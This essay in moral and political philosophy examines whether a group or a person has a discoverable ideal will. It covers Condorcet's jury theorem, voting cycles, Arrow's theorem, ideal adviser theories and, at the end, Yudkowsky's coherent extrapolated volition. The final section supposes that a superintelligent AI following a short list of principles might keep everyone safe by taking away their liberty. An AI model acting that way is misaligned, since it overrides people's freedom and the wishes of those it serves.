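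Agreement among observers doesn't always help to identify what a person truly wants. In Lee and Feldman's study, 65% of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism attributed the change to the person's true self, compared with 35% of those who read about someone becoming an alcoholic. Perhaps alcoholics do want to be sober, deep down. Or perhaps nearly everyone thinks sobriety is better, in which case asking more people would produce the same answer. Agreement is stronger evidence when the observers want different things for the person. The abbess and the atheist disagree about almost everything in the novice's life, but if she were about to step onto an unsafe bridge, both would pull her back and say that she didn't want to fall.

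## Voting theory on whether a group has one will

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much a majority's opinion is worth as evidence. His *jury theorem* is the best case for finding a common will by voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it makes three assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
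- Each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is better than one half.
- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another, like separate tosses of a slightly weighted coin.

If these hold, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, each with a chance *p* of being right, the chance that the majority is right is

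$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. Suppose three voters are each right with probability 0.55. The chance that all three are right is 0.166 and the chance that exactly two are is 0.408, so the majority is right about 57% of the time. Larger groups do much better, or much worse if *p* is below one half:

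| Each voter's chance of being right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 43% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Grofman and Feld (1988) argue in *Rousseau's General Will* that Rousseau had a similar idea. On their reading, there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and a vote among citizens trying to identify it is the most reliable way to find it. This would explain why Rousseau tells the outvoted citizen that he was mistaken. If 1,001 people met Condorcet's conditions, anyone in the minority would have a very good reason to think they were wrong.

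It might also explain Rousseau's dislike of factions. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, a debate about this reading, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) consider an assembly of nine people who are each right with probability 0.6. If they vote separately, the majority is right 73% of the time. If five of them first vote among themselves and then all back the result, they always win, and the figure falls to 68%. But Estlund thinks the bigger problem is that a faction's members are no longer answering Rousseau's question about the common good.

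Waldron adds that Rousseau needs a reason to think citizens are right more often than not. Condorcet himself thought that prejudice could make people right less than half the time, and that very large assemblies would often combine prejudice with ignorance. In that case, enlarging the assembly would make its decisions less likely to be right.

### A correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote

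The theorem can't show that a group has a common will, because it assumes there is a correct answer for the voters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this its main metaphysical assumption.

Suppose 101 villagers vote on whether to paint their hall blue or green, and each has a 55% chance of preferring blue. By the same arithmetic, blue wins about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 villagers it would almost always win. The formula shows that a large vote will probably go the way each voter leans, not that blue is the correct colour. Similarly, if we asked 1,001 people whether the novice truly wills the convent, we would get a majority even if she had no ideal will.

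The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that the correct answer exists before the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that answer could still depend on values that a society has constructed for itself, provided it did so before the vote. Because the theorem rules out an answer that the vote creates, *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, which takes the procedural reading of Rousseau, rejects the comparison with Condorcet. Those who think the common good exists before the vote can still use the theorem, but they need a separate argument that the common good exists.

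### Shared mistakes

Condorcet's assumption of independence is also hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same newspaper or heard the same misleading witness.

Suppose the villagers deciding about the marsh all rely on one surveyor's report, which has a 60% chance of being sound. Each voter has a 75% chance of being right if the report is sound and a 25% chance if it is misleading. Overall, each voter is still right 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). But a majority of 101 voters is now right about 60% of the time, and so is a majority of 1,001 or of a million. This is because a large majority is almost always right when the report is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so adding voters corrects for individual mistakes but not for a misleading report.

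Considering the sound and misleading reports separately doesn't rescue the theorem, which also assumes that voters are usually right. Their remaining errors may be independent once we hold the report fixed, but with a misleading report they are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a very large group can do only as well as the facts available to it allow.

Voters can still discuss the question. Waldron argues that independence fails when I vote for something just because you do, but not when you persuade me with a good argument. That seems right about copying, but an argument that persuades everyone also influences all their votes, and it may be a bad one. Discussion helps when what people learn from it outweighs the risk that they will all make the same mistake.

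### Majorities that go round in a circle

With three options, a group may have no consistent majority view at all. Suppose Anne, Bernard and Claire can afford one project for their village, a school, a bridge or a clinic, and rank them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | School | Bridge | Clinic |
| Bernard | Bridge | Clinic | School |
| Claire | Clinic | School | Bridge |

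Anne and Claire prefer the school to the bridge. Anne and Bernard prefer the bridge to the clinic. Bernard and Claire prefer the clinic to the school, although we might expect the opposite from the first two majorities. Whatever the village builds, two of the three would rather have something else. Condorcet discovered such cycles too.

If the villagers vote between two projects and then between the winner and the third, the third project always wins. For example, the clinic wins if the first vote is between the school and the bridge. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner.

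Each of the three people has a consistent ranking, so the first step of Bosanquet's procedure, which removes the contradictions within each person's wishes, would change nothing. With three people, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better method than voting on pairs would avoid the trouble. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method could do everything he thought we might reasonably ask of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents his result as a conflict between five conditions on any procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

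- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering.* The result is a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others want.
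- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs fails the second condition because it can produce a cycle. With three options, the *Borda count* gives an option two points each time a voter ranks it first, one point for second and none for third. It always produces a ranking but fails the fifth condition.

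Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, gives an example with 100 voters that shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Applied to the three projects, it looks like this:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | School | Bridge | Clinic |
| 35 | Bridge | Clinic | School |
| 14 | Clinic | Bridge | School |

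If the town votes on two options at a time, the school beats each of the others 51 to 49. But under the points system, the bridge gets 135 points, the school 102 and the clinic 63. The bridge wins on points because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 49 people rank the school last. Both rules seem fair, and we can't tell from the rankings alone which result is the town's will.

The same example shows what the independence condition forbids. Suppose the 51 school supporters change their minds about the bridge and the clinic, and now rank the bridge last. The bridge falls to 84 points while the school still has 102. The town's preference has switched from the bridge to the school, though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

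This also gives the school's supporters a reason to lie. If 36 of them pretend to like the bridge least, the school wins with 102 points, against 99 for each of the others. But if all 51 do this, the clinic wins with 114, and they get the project they really like least.

Some people reject the independence condition because where I rank a third option may indicate how strongly I feel about the other two. Arrow didn't want procedures to use strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. Anyone who wants to use it has to supply a common scale, which we have seen is hard even for the two women the novice might become.

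### Riker's conclusion

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from such results. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, a review of the book, he defined populism as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. That is close to Rousseau's idea of freedom. Mackie sets out the argument against it roughly as follows:

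1. Majorities may run in a cycle, which leaves no stable majority choice.
2. Whoever controls the agenda can exploit a cycle to get the result they want.
3. People may vote strategically, so their votes needn't show what they prefer.
4. Different democratic voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.
5. So we can't work back from an election result to what the voters wanted.

Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, a critical post). He thought elections are still useful for removing officials, but that removing an official isn't a correct judgement by the people about anything.

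Agenda control and strategic voting can hide a group will that exists. Cycles and the choice of voting rule can also make a group's will hard to identify, and they raise the possibility that there may be no single group ranking to find. In both cases, the conclusion depends on how often the problem arises. Riker says that even an honest result is meaningless because we can't distinguish it from a manipulated one. But if two banknotes in every hundred were forged and I couldn't tell which, I would still have good reason to accept a banknote. Mackie similarly argues that manipulation could go undetected in any one vote without going undetected in all of them.

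### Voting as fallible evidence

Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a populist can treat a vote as imperfect evidence of a people's will that exists independently of the vote, rather than defining that will as whatever the vote produces. A vote that produces a cycle may just have failed to reveal the general will. They also allowed that some questions have no correct answer, in which case any agreed convention will do. Joshua Cohen defended a similar view the same year. He described the general will in terms of an ideal procedure of deliberation or collective choice, and treated actual voting as imperfect evidence about how to achieve the general will's aims.

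This is a good reply to the claim that a cycle proves there is no common will. But treating a vote as evidence of a common will still requires a reason to believe that the will exists. Mackie objects that the reply also doesn't defeat Riker's argument about evidence. Riker could accept that there is a correct answer and still say that voting is too unreliable to find it, just as a thermometer that gives random readings is no use for measuring the temperature.

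Mackie therefore answers Riker directly, by arguing that cycles are rare. For many years theorists estimated how common cycles were by assuming that voters were equally likely to have any ranking, which is the assumption that makes cycles most likely. Under it, cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, but with even a slight departure from it, they become less likely as the number grows. Real voters do depart from it, because they live in the same world and most want such things as peace and prosperity.

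Mackie cites studies of real citizens' preferences that found cycles to be absent or trivial, and he notes that the common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he examined the cycles that scholars had reported in actual legislatures and concluded that they had not been demonstrated. He also cites laboratory experiments in which researchers assigned each participant a favourite position and paid them according to how close the group's decision came to it. Majority votes produced results around the centre, although theorists had expected them to end up almost anywhere. A later model that predicts central outcomes fitted 93% of the results.

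A cycle can still be informative. In another of Mackie's examples, again with the projects filled in, 49 voters rank the clinic first, the school second and the bridge third. Another 49 rank the bridge first, the clinic second and the school third. One voter ranks the school first, the bridge second and the clinic third. The school beats the bridge by 50 to 49, the bridge beats the clinic by 50 to 49, and the clinic beats the school by 98 to 1. These results form a cycle, but we can still be fairly sure that the town doesn't want the school.

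*Can Populism Be Defended?*, a review of Mackie's book, finds the book powerful against Riker's empirical claims but less convincing about why his theory is wrong. That verdict also seems fair for the argument about cycles. Evidence that cycles are rare can't refute Arrow's theorem, which isn't about how often they occur, but it weakens Riker's claim that election results in general are meaningless.

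Some disputes are also much more prone to cycles than others. If three people divide a sum of money by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, every division loses to another, because two people can always take the third's share and split it. Mackie accepts that theory predicts instability here, but he notes that some legislatures settle such disputes by giving everyone a share, perhaps because their members care about fairness.

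The absence of a cycle also doesn't show that a group has one will. In the town of 100 voters there is no cycle, and the school is the clear majority choice, but 49 people like it least. Mackie can accept this, because he values a voting rule for counting everyone equally and picking something near the centre of what they want. He thinks this gives us reason to respect a vote even when the majority is mistaken. He can therefore answer part of the authority question without claiming that the losers secretly agreed.

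### Combining ideal wills

As Estlund points out, Arrow's theorem applies to any way of deriving a group ranking from individual rankings, not just to voting. This includes rankings of what is in each person's interest. It therefore also applies to rankings of what each person would want if they were ideally informed, so combining what people would want after reflection, instead of their expressed wills, doesn't avoid these problems.

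Suppose Anne, Bernard and Claire have thought for years about their three projects and know everything relevant. They could still easily end up with the rankings that produced the cycle, because Anne has children, Bernard sells vegetables across the river, and Claire is often ill. If we observed their ideal wills directly, they couldn't mislead us by voting strategically, but whichever project we chose, a majority would still prefer another.

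Learning more could even create a cycle. Suppose Bernard had at first agreed with Anne, putting the school first, then the bridge, then the clinic. The school would have beaten both other projects. Then he learns that the bridge would be strong enough for his cart and the school would be too far away for his children. He now puts the bridge first, the clinic second and the school last, which gives the village a cycle.

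Better information doesn't settle which aggregation rule to use either. If the 100 townspeople became perfectly informed and kept their rankings, the school would still win under voting on pairs and the bridge would still win under the points system. They might all agree on a rule, but the 51 who want the school would have an obvious reason to prefer voting on pairs, and the other 49 to oppose it. This matters for any proposal to combine idealised wills, including coherent extrapolated volition. Arrow required a procedure to handle every possible set of rankings because we choose it before we know what people want, and we know even less about what they would want after years of reflection.

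Idealisation would help if it made people's preferences more alike, even if they still disagreed somewhat. Suppose the village has decided on a school and is arguing about how much to spend, and Anne favours £10,000, Bernard £20,000 and Claire £30,000. If each likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, £20,000 beats both of the others. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and preferences of this shape, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. The villagers can want different budgets as long as they see the options as lying along the same line.

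Grofman and Feld offer another reason for hope in their reply to Estlund and colleagues. If people are all trying to judge which option is best by roughly the same standard, then the bigger the difference between two options, the more of them should notice it, and this pattern would prevent cycles. But Grofman and Feld acknowledge that the search for a general will presupposes some shared basic values, and that the public interest may not be defined for every choice.

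Whether reflection makes people more alike in these ways is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues in which group discussion sometimes brought people's preferences closer to lying along a single line. Mackie suspects that discussion usually has this effect, but he describes how it could do the opposite. A pacifist and a belligerent nationalist who wants a different war may agree to end the present one, then stop agreeing once they hear each other's reasons.

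## What a fully informed self would want: the ideal adviser theories

No one can combine people's ideal wills without first defining one person's ideal will. The most careful modern attempts come from philosophers who wanted to define what is good for a person in terms of what that person would desire. Henry Sidgwick gave the idea its modern form in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). In a passage that Sobel quotes, he looks to what someone would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. For example, a man who wants to be a judge would have to know the hours and the salary, and also how it feels to send someone to prison.

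In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, a process in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at suitable moments. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, takes this account as a leading example of its kind. For example, a man might dread the sea because his uncle once told him that jellyfish kill most of the people they sting. His dread is irrational in Brandt's sense if it fades as he goes over the real figures, and rational if it persists, however odd it seems to other people.

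Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separated the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. His definition works like this:

1. Take an actual person, A. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. Call the result A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
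3. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A+ would pick out in this way.

On this view, what is good for a person (A) is what a fully informed and rational version of him (A+) would want him to want. The test is what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because the two may need quite different things. For instance, A+ already has all knowledge and needs no more, but he might well want A to learn something. Rosati (1995) calls A+ the "Ideal Advisor", and applies the label to Sidgwick and Brandt as well as to Railton.

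### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick and, without knowing it, dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that clear liquids would soon help, though Lonnie would find them unappetising. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

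We can find this out without meeting Lonnie-Plus. Railton imagines a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't because Tad wants what is in his interest. Lonnie could even discover his own interest by accident. If the café ran out of milk and he drank water instead and felt better, he might begin to want water when he next felt ill.

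This kind of learning depends on Lonnie's standard staying the same. He dislikes feeling ill both before and after he drinks the water. The novice choosing between the convent and the city has no such fixed standard, and whichever life she tried first would seem to have been the right one. Bykvist also describes the reverse case, of someone who would rather be single if she married and would rather be married if she stayed single. Trial and error would keep sending her back and forth between the two.

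Green ruled out the forger's life, but Railton allows that some people may be built so that unpleasant things are essential to their flourishing. We can still call what they do cruel or philistine without pretending that it could never be good for them.

### Telling the adviser the facts

In a 1988 article, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, David Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and that what people want may depend on the presentation. One nun might tell the novice that 90 of the last 100 women to take their vows were still there ten years later. Another might tell her that one woman in ten left. A third might show her photographs of the ten who left, taken on the day they went. All three accurately present the same facts, but she could easily feel differently after each. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help, since one could vividly describe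 the singing and another the cold.

Even if we gave the novice every presentation, she would have to receive them in some order and give each some weight. Sobel's idea that the adviser needs an accurate forecast suggests something better, because what an option would be like is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's description. Someone who has tasted pineapple no longer cares much how the label describes it. Similarly, if the novice knew exactly what ten years in the convent would be like for her, the statistics and photographs would matter less.

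This seems a good reply to Velleman, but it places a heavy demand on the adviser, who now needs to know what it is like to live each possible life.

### Knowing what many lives are like

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that nobody could know what a fully informed self would want, and that ideal adviser theories are therefore unworkable. Gwern summarizes the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, partly to see whether it also threatens coherent extrapolated volition. According to this summary, some experiences give information that a person can get only by having them, so the adviser can't rely on other people's reports and must live the lives she is assessing.

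The adviser could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories of the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. She would not learn what those later lives are like for someone without such memories. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many times can't find out from another kiss what it would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. Likewise, an adviser who arrives in the city with fifty years of convent memories won't experience it as the novice would.

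Or she could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life without the influence of the others, but her judgements from different lives would conflict. As a nun she might think the city noisy and trivial, and as a city-dweller she might think the convent a waste of her youth. At the end she would remember both judgements and have to weigh them, and it isn't clear which of her many characters would do that. Murphy quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, the nun loves her quiet life partly because she hasn't lived many others.

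Several writers think Sobel asks for too much. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that the adviser can judge a life without adopting its point of view, because knowing what something is like isn't itself an evaluation. In a thesis from the same year, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using a points system for ties, and accepts that the results will be rough, as our comparisons of ice cream are. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, and that hardly any method of judgement could meet this standard.

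They are surely right that we can often compare lives roughly. As a commenter on Gwern's post points out, we don't have to live through both a day with a good book and a day of being beaten up by angry baboons to know that the first is better. But the theory *defines* a person's good by what the adviser would want, rather than just using the adviser to estimate it, so anyone who says the adviser's verdict is roughly right has to explain what it is close to. A rough comparison of ice creams can be close to how much the taster enjoys each one. But the novice's two possible future selves enjoy different things, and the adviser's verdict was supposed to decide between them.

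Another commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we should call the two lives incomparable. A definition of someone's good needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't give an exact number of hairs. Railton similarly says that if A+ found several sets of wants equally appealing, A's good would be plural, and the idea of A's good would still be sound. This is a reasonable thing to say about the novice, but it means giving up the hope that an ideal adviser could tell her what to do.

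### Whether the adviser speaks for her

Rosati argues that even if an ideal adviser is possible, a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. Norlin illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how the friends feel, her adviser needs a capacity for empathy that she lacks. The adviser may then want her to be gentler. But without that empathy, she may not be moved by what the adviser wants, just as a person who hates chocolate wouldn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants him to have it.

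Railton anticipates some of this by requiring A+ to consider what he would want if he were in A's place, with A's character. The adviser can recommend tact because the blunt woman will otherwise eat her lunch alone, which she would hate. But Railton admits in a note that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he gives this advice. He compares the problem to measuring instruments that disturb what they measure, and says that we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for it, but he doesn't supply one.

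Sobel suggested in 1994 that the adviser could differ so greatly from the actual person that it would think that person better off dead. A healthy man may similarly say that he would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, since a vastly more capable mind needn't feel contempt for simpler ones. But it needn't feel sympathy for them either, and full information doesn't determine which it feels. A better answer, and one closer to Railton's definition, is that the healthy man is picturing the loss of what he has now, when he should be picturing the life of someone who may not miss it. Whether an adviser with such powers could do this is again a question about perturbation.

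Norlin suggests defining full information more narrowly, as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. The adviser would then need no strange new sensibilities. This would be enough for Lonnie, who can understand dehydration.

Loeb gives a reason to think that no such limit will be satisfactory. In his view, two intuitions make these theories attractive, and no single theory can accommodate both. The first is that a person's good must be tied to what can motivate her. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle similarly writes that the goals by which we judge a life must not be "completely alien" to the person living it. The second, which also seems obvious, is that our desires improve as we learn more. Loeb, for example, would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused.

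Each new fact or experience we give the adviser may correct a mistake, but it may also make the adviser less like the person. Brandt counted only the information available to people at the time. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day. A feverish traveller in 1750 who knew everything the doctors knew might have wanted them to bleed him, and on Brandt's view it would be hard to deny that the bleeding was good for him.

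One way to reduce the conflict is to count a person's ideals among her motives. Rosati says that people ask what kind of person to be, and that their ideals may conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that those ideals already belong to the person's motivational system. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, a kinder adviser has some claim to speak for her. This is persuasive when a person's ideals agree, but the novice may want to be both devout and worldly-wise, and those ideals would give her two advisers.

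A recent objection combines several of these worries. In Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, a man called David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his flat. Would David-Plus want him to go? Zhuang argues that Railton has no good way to explain the answer:

- If we can't tell what David-Plus would want, the account may be circular, because we would first have to know that music is good for David.
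- If we infer it from David's present love of music, his good depends on his state of mind, which doesn't fit Railton's claim that it is an independent fact.
- If we infer it from the love of music he would acquire with more experience, it is hard to see why that matters to David, who may feel nothing for music now.

The last point is Rosati's worry again, and it is serious. The others seem weaker. We don't know what David-Plus would want, which makes the evidence question harder but doesn't make the definition circular. When Railton calls values objective "though relational", he means that David's good can depend on what David is like, but not on what David *thinks* it is.

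### Why improve the desires at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), the source of the watch example, presents the theory with a dilemma. There is a clear reason to use people's actual desires, since a person's good should fit the person she actually is, but doing so implies that milk is good for Lonnie. If we use improved desires, we get better answers, but we seem to have improved the desires in order to get those answers.

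Enoch considers several ways to justify the improvement. The theory's defenders might say that it gives the right answers. He replies that many theories could be made to do that, so we need a further reason to accept this one. Defenders might also say that people try to learn more when they are unsure what is good for them. Enoch agrees, but thinks people do this because they assume there is something to find out. He makes an exception for theories that set out to replace our ordinary idea of value with a clearer one. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and others had presented their theories this way, so the exception covers many of them.

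Sobel also denies that only actual desires connect a person with her good. If I would like butter pecan ice cream once I tried it, then it suits me as I am, even though I have never wanted any. We ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask on the ground that the resulting desires wouldn't really be our own. Enoch wasn't satisfied and replied again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

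Railton's own text suggests another answer. He says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the drinks available, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them for him. These same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want them for him. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. If an event has a one in five chance of happening, a perfectly informed physicist will assign it that probability, but her confidence doesn't give it that chance.

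On this view, the adviser tracks Lonnie's good without determining it, as a well-kept watch tracks the time. But then we need to know what makes those particular facts Lonnie's *good*. Railton picks them out as the facts that Lonnie-Plus would rely on in forming his view. We can describe the decay of uranium without mentioning an ideal physicist, and we can say that water cures dehydration without mentioning an ideal Lonnie. It is much harder to say which facts make the convent good for the novice without mentioning how somebody would feel about it. Railton hoped that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day let us do without the imaginary adviser, but he didn't claim to have such a theory.

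Dorsey, an American philosopher, thinks both sides have missed that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory of this kind. In his view, subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. Correcting the novice's false beliefs about the city is a different task from working out which of her present attitudes express what she cares about, and an argument that justifies one needn't justify the other.

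Other philosophers do without the ideal adviser. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information only to find the means to it. According to Zhuang, Lin's papers of 2017 and 2019 also deny that a theory of welfare has to idealise. Hubin's approach handles the easy cases without an adviser, because Lonnie already wants to feel better and the man at the bridge already wants to live. But the novice may have no such settled want that would decide her case.

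### A hundred routes to full information

Railton saw that the order in which people learn things might matter. He thinks we often know how someone's desires would respond to a small change in belief, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of small changes might therefore take us from A to A+, but only if their order makes no difference to the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". If the order or manner of the changes does affect the result of reflection, that result is *path dependent*.

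Suppose that researchers could simulate the novice learning everything that bears on her choice. They run the simulation 100 times. Every run includes the same books, the same conversations and five years in each place, but in a different order, and she finishes every run fully informed. In 55 runs she ends up preferring the city, and in 45 the convent. The results also depend on where she began:

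| Where she spent the first five years | Prefers the city at the end | Prefers the convent at the end | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Convent | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

If the researchers follow the majority, they will tell her to choose the city. That majority could be due to chance, since a fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time. They should probably do more runs first. But even if a million runs gave the same percentages, the majority would still depend on how many runs started in each place. If 80 of the 100 had started in the convent and she had reacted at the same rates, only 40 would have ended with her preferring the city. At those rates, most runs end with her preferring the city only if more than 40% of them start there.

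Majority rule therefore assumes that there is a correct mix of starting points and that every run should count equally. It also treats the runs rather like Condorcet's voters, but nobody has shown that there is a correct answer or that each run is more likely than not to find it. If a correct answer already existed, the novice wouldn't need the runs to create one.

The researchers could instead act only on what all 100 runs agree about. They could then tell her nothing about her vocation, but they might have other useful advice. Perhaps in every run she wants to stay in touch with her sister, have her pneumonia treated, and be free to leave. Requiring unanimity is cautious, but the researchers would need a fallback where the runs disagree, presumably her expressed will. They would also need to have included the right runs, since a single run in which some book persuades her that suffering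 is good could block the treatment. Even if each run independently had a 99% chance of favouring treatment, all 100 would favour it only about 37% of the time. The researchers could require agreement among 95 runs instead, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

Or they could trust one path above all the others, such as the slowest, or one that starts in the convent because she already lives there. This gives her a definite answer, but it assumes that one order of learning is better than the other 99. The facts she learns can't show that, because she learns the same facts in every run. She could choose the order herself, but if she chooses to begin in the convent, there is already a 70% chance that she will end up preferring it, so her expressed will has largely determined the answer.

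The split result is still of some use to her. If both groups of runs really are fully informed, she can be fairly confident that neither life would be a mistake like Lonnie's about milk.

### Choosing whom to listen to

In a 2021 essay, Carlsmith considers the choice of procedure more generally. He is sympathetic to the theory and says that something like it has been his best guess about what makes things valuable. But he finds no satisfactory way to decide which idealised self a person should consult.

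We could pick the procedure without asking what the person thinks of it, and the natural choice is to give them full information. Carlsmith points out that a mind with full information would be nothing like an ordinary human mind. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and can't explain why in terms the actual Carlsmith could follow. Carlsmith himself can see the appeal of the alternative, a world of happy puppies. He can't tell whether the larger mind has found something precious or gone badly wrong, and he doubts there has to be an answer.

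We can't always choose the procedure by asking which one the person favours now, because she may be torn between several. Doing so would also make her opinions about procedures immune to correction, when the point was to let her be wrong about what she values. Asking which procedure she would favour if she were improved doesn't help, because we would first have to know how to improve her. Her approval after the procedure isn't enough either, because a brainwashed person may be very glad of the brainwashing.

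One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If her ideal self has read the novel, that self is an egoist. Someone has to decide whether reading it counts as learning about life or being corrupted by a clever book, and after reading it she would say it was learning.

Carlsmith allows that different procedures may agree about a good deal. He thinks it unlikely, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their time eating bricks. Where they disagree, he concludes that none of them has authority over him unless he chooses to give it. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every procedure led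 to it. He thinks we still have to decide how to respond to facts about what we would want under other conditions, and that these decisions partly create our values rather than just discovering them.

This view leaves room for ordinary mistakes. Carlsmith accepts that someone who already values a thing can be wrong about how to get it, so Lonnie is still wrong about the milk. The view is also natural when the runs split 55 to 45. It is harder to accept if all 100 runs, including the 50 that began in the convent, ended with the novice preferring the city. She could still refuse to be guided by them, but it would be very odd not to ask what she had learned in every one. Carlsmith also says he has no worked-out account of how to make a choice that creates one's values without being arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that there is one.

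In a comment on the essay, Lukas Gloor argued that only someone whose values are still largely unformed has nothing to lose by trusting reflection anyway. If all good procedures lead to the same answer, she gains by following one, and if they don't, every outcome is as good as any other for her. A person with firm convictions might give up something she thinks worth fighting for and end up wherever a more or less arbitrary procedure took her. Carlsmith replied that this seemed plausible, though he thought that people who are unsure of their values might also have reason to prefer cautious procedures. A novice who is already certain of her vocation would therefore risk more by submitting it to the 100 runs than one who has never been able to decide.

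## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what people would agree in wanting

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed putting everyone alive through something like the novice's hundred runs and having an AI act on the wishes that people ended up sharing. The AI would be a superintelligence, far more capable than any human. He asked what such a machine should do if its programmers could make it do anything in particular, and he thought that gaining this control was the harder problem.

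Yudkowsky wanted the AI to find its instructions in people's minds, looking beyond what they would say today, rather than in a short list of moral principles. He thought giving it such a list would be a mistake even if it followed the list perfectly. People have hundreds of motives, and an AI with ten principles would ignore whatever the list left out, so it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. He also doubted that any programmers were wise enough to write the list.

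### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, which correspond to his expressed will and his ideal will. He gives four ways of saying what would be wrong with simply handing over box A:

- Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B.
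- He would look back with regret if he took box A, but not if he took box B.
- He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for A only because he thought it was that box.
- He would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four descriptions lead to the same conclusion about Fred, as they would about the man at Mill's bridge. They can lead to different conclusions about the novice, who might be somewhat happier in the city but have no regrets in either place. Anyone who generalises from Fred therefore has to decide which of the four matters. Yudkowsky relies mostly on the last but gives some weight to regret.

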